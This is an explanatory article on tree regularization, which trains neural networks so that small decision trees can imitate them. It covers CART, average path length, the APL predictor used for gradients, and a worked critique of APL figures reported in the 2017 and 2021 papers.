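# Tree regularization: training neural networks that small decision trees can imitate

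## What does it mean to train a network that a small tree can imitate?

Tree regularization trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can reproduce most of its predictions. A neural network turns an input, such as a patient's vital signs, into a prediction through thousands of multiplications and additions, too many for anyone to follow by hand. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Tree regularization keeps the network but adds a training penalty that grows with the size of the tree that imitates it. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, mainly with medical predictions in mind.

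### Decision trees

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center monitored 215 patients after a heart attack, recording 19 variables for each and whether the patient survived more than 30 days. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* recounts how the statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors turned these records into a test of three questions. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the thresholds. The test classifies a patient as high risk, without further questions, if their systolic blood pressure fell below 91 in the first 24 hours. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is low risk. An older patient is high risk if they have sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, and low risk if they don't.

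Each question is a node of the tree, the first question is the root, and each final answer is a leaf. Some patients reach a leaf after one question and others after three. The tree doesn't use 16 of the 19 variables. Even so, Todd and Gigerenzer report that it classified heart attack patients more accurately than some rather complex statistical methods.

Breiman and his co-authors called their algorithm for building such trees CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees. CART begins with all the cases at the root and tries every question of the form "is this variable at most c?". Only values that occur in the data matter as thresholds, so the heart attack records offer at most 215 × 19 = 4,085 candidates. To compare them, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. The usual one is the Gini impurity,

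$$1-\sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $j$. It is zero when every case has the same class, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5 when they are equally common.

Suppose 20 patients out of 100 die, which gives an impurity of 0.32. A question about blood pressure splits the patients into a group of 20, of whom 14 die, and a group of 80, of whom 6 die. The two groups have impurities of 0.42 and about 0.14. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.195, so the question lowers the impurity by 0.125. CART picks the question with the largest drop, then repeats the search inside each group.

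This procedure is greedy because it takes the best single split at each step and never revisits the choice. Finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general, and greedy algorithms cannot guarantee it, as *Decision Trees* warns in the documentation for scikit-learn, the Python library whose version of CART Wu and colleagues used. For example, a label might be positive when exactly one of two conditions holds. If all four combinations are equally common, neither condition lowers the impurity on its own, so the greedy search has no basis for choosing between them at the root, even though a tree with two levels of splits would classify every case correctly.

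CART can keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class, but by then it has usually fitted noise in the data. Pruning shrinks the tree by replacing branches with leaves. Breiman and his co-authors pruned to minimise $R(T)+\alpha|T|$, where $R(T)$ is the tree's error, $|T|$ is its number of leaves, and $\alpha$ is the penalty per leaf. Wu and colleagues use a simpler method, working up from the leaves and removing a node whenever doing so lowers the error on a separate validation set.

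Each question in a CART tree tests a single variable, so on a plot of two variables every split is a vertical or horizontal line, called an axis-aligned split. A tree can therefore only approximate a diagonal or curved boundary with a staircase, and finer steps require more questions.

### Loss, penalties and simulatable models

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs and intermediate results, until a measure of prediction error called the loss is low. Practitioners often add a second term, a penalty on some property of the weights that they would like to keep small:

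$$\min_W \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat{y}_n(x_n,W)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Psi(W)$$

Here $W$ stands for all the weights, $x_n$ is the $n$-th training input, $y_n$ is its true label and $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's prediction. The penalty is $\Psi$, and its strength $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts relative to prediction error. At $\lambda=0$, only the error matters.

The two standard choices for $\Psi$ are the L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of their absolute values. The L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so large weights shrink a lot and small ones barely change. The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, so many weights end up at exactly zero. Lecture slides from San Diego State University call such a weight vector "sparse". People usually add either penalty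 to improve performance on new data. Fleuret, in *L2 and L1 penalties*, says the L2 penalty increases training error but reduces the gap between training and test error.

Both penalties tend to smooth or simplify what a network does, which sometimes makes it easier to understand, but neither measures whether a person could follow the prediction. Wu and colleagues wanted that property, and they took their definition of it from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which tried to bring order to a literature that used "interpretable" to mean many different things. On one strict reading, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The heart attack tree is simulatable, but a network with even a few dozen units is not.

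Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and the definition does not favour trees as such. A deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path any one case takes through it, so a large tree may be quick to use but impossible to understand as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still uses the definition and caps the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

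A small tree can help a clinician notice when a model's predictions would be dangerous to act on. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have given them less of the care that kept them alive. Test accuracy would not reveal the problem, since the model is correct about the data. A doctor who saw "asthma?" in a tree, with the lower risk on the "yes" branch, would have a good chance of catching it. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that with a simulatable model, clinicians can check each step against what they know, change an input slightly to see what happens, and notice when a prediction rests on a bias in the records.

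### Fitting a tree to a finished network

People were extracting trees from neural networks long before 2017. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The algorithm treats the trained network as a black box, labeling examples with the network's predictions and fitting a tree to them. When it runs short of examples deep in the tree, it generates new inputs and uses the network to label them, which an algorithm limited to a fixed data set cannot do.

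On a heart disease data set, the networks classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted trees 81.8%. Trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm fitted directly to the true labels got 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik also measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. It was 94.1% on the heart disease data and 85.7% on a task of recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence. But the networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The trees also had an advantage, since a single TREPAN question can combine several conditions ("do at least two of these three hold?"). Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions, and they conceded that in some domains a faithful description of the network might need a very large tree.

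The main weakness of extracting a tree from a trained network is that, if the network's behaviour is complicated, a small tree will often disagree with it and a faithful tree will be too large to read. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, write that unregularized networks "have no incentive to be simulable". The loss rewards correct predictions, and a boundary with hundreds of small wiggles does not increase it if the boundary classifies the training data well. Extraction is still common. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, records the actions that a trained network chooses in many situations, fits a tree to them, and then prunes the tree to make it readable.

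### Putting the tree into the training objective

Wu and colleagues made the tree part of training instead of fitting it afterward. They reasoned that many different networks often reach similar accuracy on the same task, so training might as well produce one that a small tree can imitate.

To do this, Wu and colleagues replace $\Psi(W)$ in the objective above with a new penalty, $\Omega(W)$. They run the network with its current weights (the target network) on a set of training inputs, record its yes-or-no predictions, and fit a decision tree to them. The penalty is the size of that tree, measured as the average number of questions it takes to reach an answer.

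The tree in the middle step is the proxy tree. It learns from the network's predictions rather than the true labels, so a good proxy tree reproduces the network's mistakes. A standalone tree learns from the true labels, without a network.

Like CART's pruning rule, the new objective adds a constant times the size of a tree to the error. But pruning changes the tree, whereas tree regularization changes the network and uses the tree only to measure it. Minimizing the penalty alone could produce a network that gives every patient the same answer, because a tree with no questions can imitate it. The loss term rules that network out unless $\lambda$ is too large. The trained network has as many weights as before, and a person who wants to follow a prediction reads the proxy tree, which agrees with the network on most inputs but not all.

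A toy problem shows what the penalty does. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 points from the unit square and labelled a point positive if it lay above the parabola $y=5(x-0.5)^2+0.4$. (An appendix to the 2017 paper gives the number as 200, but the 2021 paper repeats 500.) They flipped 10% of the labels in a band around the curve, so that an overly flexible network would have noise to fit, and held out 30% of the points for testing. They deliberately chose such a network, with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units. Classifying one point with it by hand would take about 11,200 multiplications. They trained it with an L1, an L2 or a tree penalty, each at many values of $\lambda$.

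The shape of the decision boundary, the line where a network's answer flips from negative to positive, depended on the penalty. It had sharp corners under L1, was round under L2, and ran in horizontal and vertical steps under the tree penalty. Raising $\lambda$ simplified all of the boundaries, but the strongest L1 and L2 penalties left something close to a straight line, which is a poor description of a parabola. The tree penalty could simplify the boundary a lot and still leave a usable shape, because a small tree can approximate the parabola fairly well. A box with its floor at $y=0.49$ and its walls at $x=0.24$ and $x=0.76$ takes three questions to describe and agrees with the true parabola on about 93% of the square, compared with 72% for answering "negative" everywhere.

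Wu and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among networks whose proxy trees needed fewer than five questions on average, those trained with the tree penalty had higher AUC than those trained with L1 or L2, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

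This comparison favours the tree penalty because it ranks networks by a quantity that only the tree penalty is designed to reduce, so it is unsurprising that L1 and L2 did not win. But the true boundary is a smooth curve, which does not suit a tree. The demonstration therefore shows that the penalty can change a network's behaviour and that, on an easy problem, the changed network still predicts well. With only two input variables, though, anyone could look at the boundary directly and would not need a tree.

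Most of the 2017 paper deals with harder data, for which nobody can draw the decision boundary: hourly records of intensive care patients with sepsis, treatment histories of people with HIV, and recorded speech. Because these data are sequences, Wu and colleagues used gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads a sequence one time step at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. Its gates control how much of the old state it keeps at each step.

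*Beyond Sparsity*, published in 2018 at AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, uses the global penalty, with one proxy tree for all inputs. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at AAAI 2020, replaced the single tree with a separate one for each of several predefined regions of the input space, such as patients at different levels of risk. A longer paper by Wu and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in September 2021, brings the two penalties together and extends the experiments to images.

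## How is the size of the imitating tree measured?

Wu and colleagues measure the proxy tree's size by its average path length (APL), the mean number of decision nodes an input passes through. They take this mean over a fixed set of training inputs, called the reference set.

### The calculation

For a network with a given set of weights, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network on every input in the reference set and turn each predicted probability into a yes or a no, usually with a cut-off of 0.5.
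2. Fit a decision tree to these answers with CART.
3. Prune the tree.
4. Count the questions on each input's path and take the mean.

For a reference set of $N$ inputs, the result is

$$\Omega(W)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{PathLength}(\text{tree},x_n).$$

A small change in the network's weights usually leaves the tree unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly. APL therefore has no useful gradient, so training uses a second, small network (the APL predictor) to estimate APL.

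Step 1 discards the network's confidence, so predicted risks of 51% and 99% both count as a yes. This matters for rare outcomes, where a network may never predict a risk above 50%. Its proxy tree is then a single leaf with an APL of zero. Such a network could in principle still have a perfect AUC, since AUC depends only on how well the network ranks patients from low to high risk.

For sequence data, each time step is a separate input to the tree. The sepsis trees that Wu and colleagues published in 2021 cover 100,852 patient-hours, and every question in them uses a measurement from a single hour. The tree has no access to the GRU's hidden state, so it can reproduce a prediction based on a trend only if the trend shows in the current values.

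The minimum number of reference inputs that a leaf must contain, which is set in step 2, strongly affects the result. In 2017 Wu and colleagues set no minimum for the parabola problem, 25 for a synthetic sequence task, 1,000 for sepsis and HIV, and 5,000 for speech. The 2021 paper gives 1,000 for all three real data sets, including speech. With 100,852 patient-hours and at least 1,000 in each leaf, a sepsis tree can have at most 100 leaves and 99 questions for any network.

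The minimum leaf size makes trees smaller partly by allowing their answers to differ from the network's. In the published tree for hospital mortality, one leaf holds exactly 1,000 patient-hours. The network gave one answer for 486 of them and the other for 514, so the tree's single answer for that leaf matches the network's only about half the time. Without the minimum, CART could have kept splitting, and the APL would have been higher. Two APLs are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same minimum, and the papers aren't entirely consistent about it. The published tree for HIV patients' adherence to treatment has a leaf with 57 cases, although the stated minimum is 1,000.

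Step 3 prunes a node when removing it lowers the squared validation error, but it isn't clear what the error is measured against. The formula in the 2017 appendix compares the tree's output with $y_n$, the paper's symbol for the true label, not with the network's prediction. This may be loose notation. Taken literally, the formula means that pruning favours branches that predict the real outcome over branches that copy the network, and that APL measures a tree partway between a proxy tree and a standalone tree.

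Some networks predict several outcomes at once (five for sepsis, fifteen for HIV). Each outcome has its own tree, and the appendix tables report the sum of the trees' APLs, so a total of 48 for sepsis averages just under ten per tree. The sum counts a question twice if it appears in two trees, although a person working through both would only need to look up the answer once.

### Two trees worked by hand

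The synthetic sequence task, which Wu and colleagues call signal-and-noise, is small enough to check the arithmetic. It has 100 sequences of 50 time steps, or 5,000 inputs. Each input has 14 binary features, seven of which are noise. Wu and colleagues printed two proxy trees for the task, with the number of inputs in every leaf. Each tree imitates a GRU with 25 hidden units, one trained with penalty strength $\lambda=1{,}000$ and the other with $\lambda=1$.

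The tree at $\lambda=1{,}000$ has three questions. The first is whether feature 0 is on. If it is off, the answer is no, and that settles 2,546 of the 5,000 inputs. The second question, about feature 3, settles another 1,744. The remaining 710 inputs need a third question, about feature 4. The APL is

$$\frac{2546\times 1+1744\times 2+710\times 3}{5000}=1.63.$$

The tree at $\lambda=1$ has nine questions. It starts with the same three features, in a slightly different order, and then needs six more questions to sort out 1,418 inputs for which the other tree simply answers no. The longest paths have eight questions, and 770 inputs go all the way down them. The APL is

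$$\frac{2546\cdot 1+449\cdot 2+587\cdot 3+161\cdot 4+153\cdot 5+334\cdot 6+770\cdot 8}{5000}=2.96.$$

The second tree has three times as many questions as the first, but its APL is only 81% higher. The reason is clearer if we sum the APL by question instead of by leaf. Each question adds the share of inputs that reach it. The root adds 1, because every input passes through it. Only 392 and 378 inputs reach the two deepest questions in the larger tree, so these two of the tree's nine questions together add just 0.15, about a twentieth of its APL.

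### Short paths in a large tree

Wu and colleagues considered measuring the tree's size by counting its nodes but decided against it. Simulating a prediction requires following only one path through the tree. They argue that a node count could penalize an accurate tree that handles most inputs quickly but uses complicated logic for a few outliers.

That is a reasonable argument, but Lipton points out that a tree can grow much faster than its paths. The gap between tree size and path length can be large, for example, when inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and a network answers yes above the diagonal $y=x$ and no below it.

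A tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase by splitting the square in half at $x=0.5$, then splitting each half at $y=0.5$. These three splits produce four quarters, each reached after two questions. The top-left quarter lies entirely above the diagonal and the bottom-right quarter entirely below it, so neither needs further splitting. The other two are smaller copies of the original problem, and three more splits divide each in the same way.

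Write $A_m$ for the APL after $m$ rounds of this. Every input goes through two questions, and half of the inputs then land in a quarter that needs the remaining $m-1$ rounds. Hence

$$A_m = 2+\tfrac12 A_{m-1},\qquad A_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A_m=4\,(1-2^{-m}).$$

After $m$ rounds, the tree has $S_m=3+2S_{m-1}=3(2^m-1)$ splits, and the unfinished squares along the diagonal cover a fraction $2^{-m}$ of the area. The tree gives a single answer in each of these squares and is wrong on half of it, so its error is $2^{-(m+1)}$.

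| Rounds | APL | Splits in the tree | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 21 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.875 | 93 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3.996 | 3,069 | 0.05% |

The APL never reaches 4, while the tree grows without limit. After round 3, a penalty on APL has almost nothing left to push against: going from 21 splits to 3,069 costs half a question. (CART would not build exactly this tree. It would make the first cut at 0.5, but in the left half it would place the next one near $y=0.32$, because that lowers the Gini impurity more.)

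The average also doesn't show which inputs have long paths. At five rounds, one input in 16 needs all ten questions, and those inputs are closest to the boundary. In a hospital, these would be the borderline patients, whose predictions a doctor might most want to check.

In practice, much of the limit on the tree's total size comes from the minimum leaf size rather than from APL. If every leaf must hold at least 1% of the reference set, as in the sepsis experiments, the construction has to stop after round 3, because each square in round 4 holds only 0.4% of the inputs. The resulting tree has an error of 6.3% and 21 questions, which is still a lot to read for an APL of 3.5.

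The better measure depends on what the tree is for. A nurse who wants to follow one patient's prediction cares about path length. Someone looking for a dangerous rule, such as the one that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, has to read every question, including those that few patients reach, so node count better reflects the effort involved. The paper could easily have reported both measures, since the same tree provides them.

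### Whose smallest tree?

APL measures the size of the tree that CART finds, which may be larger than necessary. CART's greedy search does badly, for example, on a label that is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds. The smallest tree for this label has three questions and an APL of 2, but small chance imbalances in the data can lead CART to split first on an irrelevant variable. It then has to build the three-question tree on both sides, for a total of seven questions and an APL of 3. Each further irrelevant question at the top adds one to the APL and roughly doubles the number of questions. The penalty would then overstate the network's complexity, and training might steer the network away from a rule that a person can state in one sentence.

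The type of question matters even more. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use sparse oblique trees, where a question can compare a weighted sum of a few variables with a threshold. For the diagonal boundary, a single question of this type ("is $y-x$ greater than zero?") replaces the entire staircase and makes no errors, so the same network's APL drops from nearly 4 to 1. A weighted sum takes more work by hand than reading off one value, so a question in an oblique tree isn't equivalent to a question in a CART tree. Still, whether a small tree can imitate a network depends on the family of trees as well as the network. Wu and colleagues' choice of trees favours networks with boxy decision boundaries.

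### Reported path lengths that are too long

Some of the APLs in the 2017 paper can't be path lengths. In the signal-and-noise task, every feature is binary. Once a path has tested a feature, all the inputs left on that path have the same value for it, so testing it again would not separate them. With 14 features, no path can have more than 14 questions, so the average can't exceed 14 either. Yet the paper's appendix reports an APL of 37.08 for one GRU, and 18 of the 28 models in that table have APLs above 14. The text of the 2021 paper still says that networks with L1 or L2 penalties need an APL "over 25" on this task.

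The printed trees are far smaller than that. At $\lambda=0.01$, where the tree penalty has little weight, one of them has 14 questions, and its APL, calculated from the leaf counts, is 3.85.

Two other ways of counting nodes don't explain the numbers in the table either. scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure*, a guide to the library that Wu and colleagues used, distinguishes the depth of a node, the nodes an input passes through, and the leaf where it ends up. Counting the nodes on the path, including the leaf, would add exactly one to each path length. The results would then lie between 1 and 15, but the table contains both 0.000 and 37.08. The entries can't be total node counts either, because those are whole numbers and most of the entries are not.

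The decimals look like averages over the 5,000 inputs. Such an average is a multiple of 0.0002, so its fourth decimal must be even. Twelve entries in the table have a non-zero fourth decimal, and it is even in eleven of them.

Someone probably averaged the leaves' identification numbers. The library's "apply" function, which might seem useful here, returns the index of the leaf that each sample reaches, according to the documentation of OCaml's *package sklearn*, a version of the library for another programming language. This index is a number between zero and the tree's node count, and it labels the leaf rather than measuring its distance from the root. If the tree is a single leaf, the label is 0. In a tree with several dozen nodes, the average label can easily exceed 14.

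For comparison, code on DagsHub, a hosting site for machine learning projects, correctly computes an average depth. It counts depth on the way down from the root to each leaf, then weights each leaf's depth by the share of samples that end there.

The sepsis results can be used to test this explanation. For a GRU with 100 hidden units at $\lambda=2{,}000$, the 2017 appendix gives a total APL of 48.2 over five outcomes. The 2021 paper prints the trees for four of those outcomes at the same setting, including all the leaf counts. The table below shows two calculations from those counts and includes the two earlier signal-and-noise trees. The leaf labels assume scikit-learn's usual order, which numbers everything on the "yes" side of a question before anything on the "no" side.

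| Proxy tree | Questions | APL | Average leaf label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-and-noise, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 3 | 1.63 | 2.29 |
| Signal-and-noise, $\lambda=1$ | 9 | 2.96 | 7.69 |
| Sepsis: hospital mortality | 13 | 3.09 | 17.22 |
| Sepsis: 90-day mortality | 8 | 2.32 | 8.17 |
| Sepsis: mechanical ventilation | 7 | 1.79 | 3.65 |
| Sepsis: maximum vasopressor dose | 4 | 1.17 | 7.82 |

The true APLs of the four sepsis trees add up to 8.4. To reach the reported 48.2, the missing tree, for the median dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), would need an APL of almost 40. A tree with at most 100 leaves can only have an APL that high if it is close to one long chain of questions. The four trees' average leaf labels add up to 36.8, which leaves 11.4 for the missing tree, well within the range of the other four.

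This is fairly strong evidence, though it comes only from the printed numbers. The code that Wu and colleagues released with the 2017 paper would settle the question. One mismatch remains under any way of counting. Both papers report that seven of ten signal-and-noise runs at $\lambda=7{,}000$ produced the same tree. The 2021 paper shows that tree, which has three questions, though the caption gives $\lambda$ as 1,000. Three questions make seven nodes, so the highest possible label is 6, yet the appendix lists an APL of 22.46 at $\lambda=7{,}000$, for a GRU with 20 hidden units instead of 25. Either the two sets of results come from networks that behaved very differently or one of the values of $\lambda$ is wrong.

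If the explanation is right, the error makes the four sepsis trees look harder to use than they are, because they need about a quarter as many questions per prediction as their scores indicate.

The comparisons between models are harder to defend, because the average label depends on where the common cases fall in the tree as well as on the tree's size. The vasopressor tree has four questions and needs only one of them for 90% of patient-hours, but those patient-hours all land in the leaf with the highest label. As a result, its score is more than twice that of the ventilation tree, which has seven questions and a longer average path. Recoding a variable also changes the score. If feature 0 in the three-question signal-and-noise tree meant "off" instead of "on", the tree would be no different for a reader, but its average label would rise from 2.29 to 4.35.

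Wu and colleagues scored all their models on the same scale, so the broad pattern probably survives. A network with a score of 60 almost certainly has a bigger tree than one with a score of 5, but a small gap is much weaker evidence of a difference in size. If the training penalty used the same function as the tables, the tree-regularized networks were trained to reduce the average label directly, while the L1 and L2 networks were not. The highest label in a tree is one less than its number of nodes, so the published scores may track node count, the measure Wu and colleagues rejected, more closely than path length. It is safest to read an APL quoted from either paper as a rough complexity score, not as a number of questions.

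## How can gradient descent shrink a tree?

Gradient descent calculates how much a tiny change in each of a network's weights would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This works for an L2 penalty, since the derivative of $w^2$ is $2w$, but not for APL, because a tiny change in a weight almost always leaves APL unchanged. Wu and colleagues use the slope of the APL predictor's estimate instead.

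### Why the gradient is zero

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, $t$, and outputs yes for any input above $t$. The reference set is the whole numbers from 1 to 10. At $t=5.5$ the proxy tree needs one question, so the APL is 1, and it is still 1 at $t=5.6$ and $t=9.9$. At $t=10$ every output is no, the tree becomes a single leaf, and the APL drops to 0. The derivative is zero on both sides of the drop and undefined at it, so the derivative at $t=5.5$ doesn't indicate where to find a smaller tree.

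A real network has the same problem in thousands of dimensions. APL depends on the weights only through the network's yes-or-no answers on the reference set. With $N$ reference inputs there are at most $2^N$ patterns of answers, and each pattern produces one tree and one APL. A small change in the weights shifts the predicted probabilities slightly, but an answer changes only when a probability crosses 0.5. The space of possible weights therefore divides into regions where APL is constant. The gradient is zero inside each region and doesn't exist on the borders.

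Dropping the 0.5 cut-off and fitting the tree to the predicted probability would not help. The fitting algorithm would still pick one split over all the others, and a small change in the probabilities rarely changes which one it picks. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of tree to regularize a GRU that predicts whether a power grid will stay stable after a fault. The tree's average depth is as flat as APL, so the method also needs a predictor.

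### The APL predictor

The predictor takes the target network's entire weight vector $W$ as its input and returns one number, $\hat\Omega(W,\xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for the predictor's own weights. It has one hidden layer of 25 units. To fit it, Wu and colleagues collect pairs, each made up of a weight vector $W_j$ and the true APL $\Omega(W_j)$, which they obtain by actually fitting a tree. They then minimise the squared error over the $J$ pairs:

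$$\min_{\xi}\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j,\xi)\big)^2+\epsilon\,\lVert\xi\rVert_2^2$$

The last term is an ordinary L2 penalty on the predictor, with strength $\epsilon$. The target network's objective is the same as before, except that the estimate replaces the true APL:

$$\min_W\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y_n(x_n,W)\big)+\lambda\,\hat\Omega(W,\xi)$$

Training alternates between the two. In outline, the 2017 version runs like this:

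```
pairs ← random weight vectors and weights from unpenalized runs,
        each with its true APL
fit the predictor's weights ξ to the pairs

repeat for each batch of training data:
    compute the prediction loss on the batch
    add λ × predicted APL of the current weights W
    move W one step down the gradient of the sum (ξ stays fixed)

    run the network on the reference set, fit a tree, prune it
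    add (W, true APL) to the pairs and discard the oldest

    at fixed intervals:
        refit ξ to the pairs (W stays fixed)
```

The tree never enters the gradient. It only supplies the numbers that the predictor learns from.

With so small a predictor, it is easy to see what the penalty can do. Let $u_k$ be the weights leading into hidden unit $k$, $c_k$ its offset, $a_k$ the weight leading out of it, $b$ a constant and $s$ the activation function. Then

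$$\hat\Omega(W)=b+\sum_{k=1}^{25}a_k\,s(u_k\cdot W+c_k),\qquad \nabla_W\hat\Omega=\sum_{k=1}^{25}a_k\,s'(u_k\cdot W+c_k)\,u_k.$$

The gradient is always a combination of the 25 vectors $u_k$, so between refits the penalty can push the target network along only 25 directions, however many weights the network has. An L2 penalty, by comparison, acts on every weight separately.

### Keeping the predictor accurate

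Early in training, the predictor has few pairs to learn from, because each step of the target network yields only one, while $W$ may have thousands of entries. In 2017 Wu and colleagues generated more pairs by drawing weight vectors at random and measuring the APL of the resulting networks. They also trained several copies of the target network without a penalty, each from different starting weights, and added pairs from those copies.

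As the target network moves away from its initial weights, the early pairs describe networks that no longer resemble it. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only a moving window of recent pairs, usually 50 for the toy problems and 100 for the real data, and refitted the predictor at regular intervals. On the medical and speech data, each refit went through the pairs 5,000 times. They chose the window by trial and error, and write that the right settings depend on the learning rate and the size of the data set.

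Making the predictor larger did not help. With 100 hidden units instead of 25, it estimated APL extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly got worse, which is typical of overfitting. The 2021 paper gives two other reasons for using a small predictor: it is faster, and a complex one "would no longer preserve" interpretability. The second reason is hard to follow, because nobody reads the predictor to understand the network's predictions.

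These measures were enough for a single predictor but not for the regional penalty, which needs one per region. In the preprint of the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues report that with some hyperparameters the predictors could not estimate APL accurately, "causing regularization to fail", and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions. They also found that the random weights and restarts "introduced more noise than signal".

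They replaced both with mixtures of recent weights. To make a new weight vector, they draw $J$ non-negative numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_J$ that add up to one, using a Dirichlet distribution, and compute

$$W_{\text{new}}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j W_j.$$

They then fit a tree to the mixed network's predictions to get its true APL. They used 250 mixtures per refit on four standard tabular data sets and 1,000 on a synthetic one. A mixture lies among networks from recent training steps, so it is more likely than a random vector to resemble the network's next state.

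It may not lie very close to that state, though. In the most common form of the Dirichlet distribution, every mixture is equally likely, so the mixtures cluster around the average of the recorded vectors. Their spread is smaller than the recorded vectors' spread by a factor of $\sqrt{J+1}$, or about ten when $J=100$. If the window holds the last 100 steps, the average is roughly where the network was 50 steps ago. Most of the extra data would then describe a small neighbourhood that the network has already left.

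The true APLs were noisy as well. Two runs of CART on identical answers can produce trees of different sizes, and then no predictor could match both sizes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the software searching only a random subset of the features at each split. By default, scikit-learn searches all the features but in a random order, so it can still produce different trees when splits are equally good. Fixing the random seed removes the variation.

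Pruning removes a related kind of noise. CART may split a group even when both halves get the same answer, which adds a question without changing any predictions. Trees that give the same answers can therefore have different APLs, and pruning tends to reduce them to one tree. The preprint presents pruning as an addition to the original method, although the 2017 appendix already describes it. The newer algorithm does, however, check each branch against the network's own answers on held-out inputs instead of the true labels in the 2017 formula.

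The last fix is a low learning rate. With a high one, a single step can change the decision boundary so much that earlier APLs poorly predict the next one. Wu and colleagues saw APL swing between high and low values while the predictor was "effectively memorizing" the most recent value. For the tabular data, they used a rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the rate they used for the medical data in 2017.

### How much the fixes help

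Wu and colleagues measured the predictor's squared error over 500 epochs (passes through the training data) with and without two of these changes.

| Setting | Mean squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixtures | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Trees fitted with random choices | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Trees fitted with a fixed seed | 0.024 | 0.371 |

Each change cuts the mean squared error by almost four fifths. The typical error (the square root, in the same units as APL) falls from 0.26 to 0.12 with mixtures and from 0.34 to 0.15 with a fixed seed. The two comparisons must come from somewhat different set-ups, since their lower errors would otherwise match.

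Wu and colleagues also removed the fixes on a synthetic problem with 25 regions and plotted the resulting boundaries. Without mixtures, the network learned much the same boundary as it did with no penalty. Without pruning and fixed seeds, the boundaries were strangely shaped. A high learning rate produced a trivial boundary. With all the fixes, the network found a sensible boundary. These are single plots of a deliberately difficult case, but they show that a bad predictor can either make the penalty useless or let it dominate training.

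In the power grid study, Wang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their data grow by one pair per epoch, so in the early epochs they add noisy copies of the current weights until they have 20 pairs. This reduced the predictor's average error from 1.122 to 0.722, and Dirichlet noise did about as well, at 0.726. They also gave much less weight to pairs from the first half of training. Together, these two changes raised fidelity from 83.1% to 84.7%, or about eight cases in a test set of 500, and barely changed the network's accuracy. The penalty in this test was weak, so a better predictor could make little difference. They present the version without extra data as the earlier method, which is a little unfair, since Wu and colleagues had added random weights and restarts from the beginning.

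These numbers all measure how well the predictor estimates APL, but training uses only the predictor's gradient. If APL changes slowly and refits are frequent, a predictor that always returned the latest APL would have a small error, but its gradient would be zero, so the penalty would have no effect. A direct test would be to take a small step down the predictor's gradient, fit a new tree and check whether the true APL fell. The same test with steps in random directions would give a baseline.

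The best evidence that the predictor's gradient is informative comes from the parabola problem, where only the tree penalty produced a stepped boundary. The prediction loss does not reward steps, so the network probably found them because the gradient pointed, at least roughly, towards functions that a small tree can imitate. However, that network had only two inputs and about 11,000 weights.

### A million weights and a hundred pairs

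The sepsis GRU with 100 hidden units has 41,400 weights. Each of the predictor's 25 hidden units needs a connection to every one of them, so the predictor's first layer has

$$41{,}400\times 25=1{,}035{,}000$$

weights. Wu and colleagues fit it to about 100 recorded pairs plus whatever they add by augmentation, which leaves around 10,000 weights to set for every recorded pair. They expected the predictor to be "a much smaller model" than the target network in general. It has fewer units, but since its first layer alone holds 25 weights for each weight in the target network, it is always at least 25 times as large.

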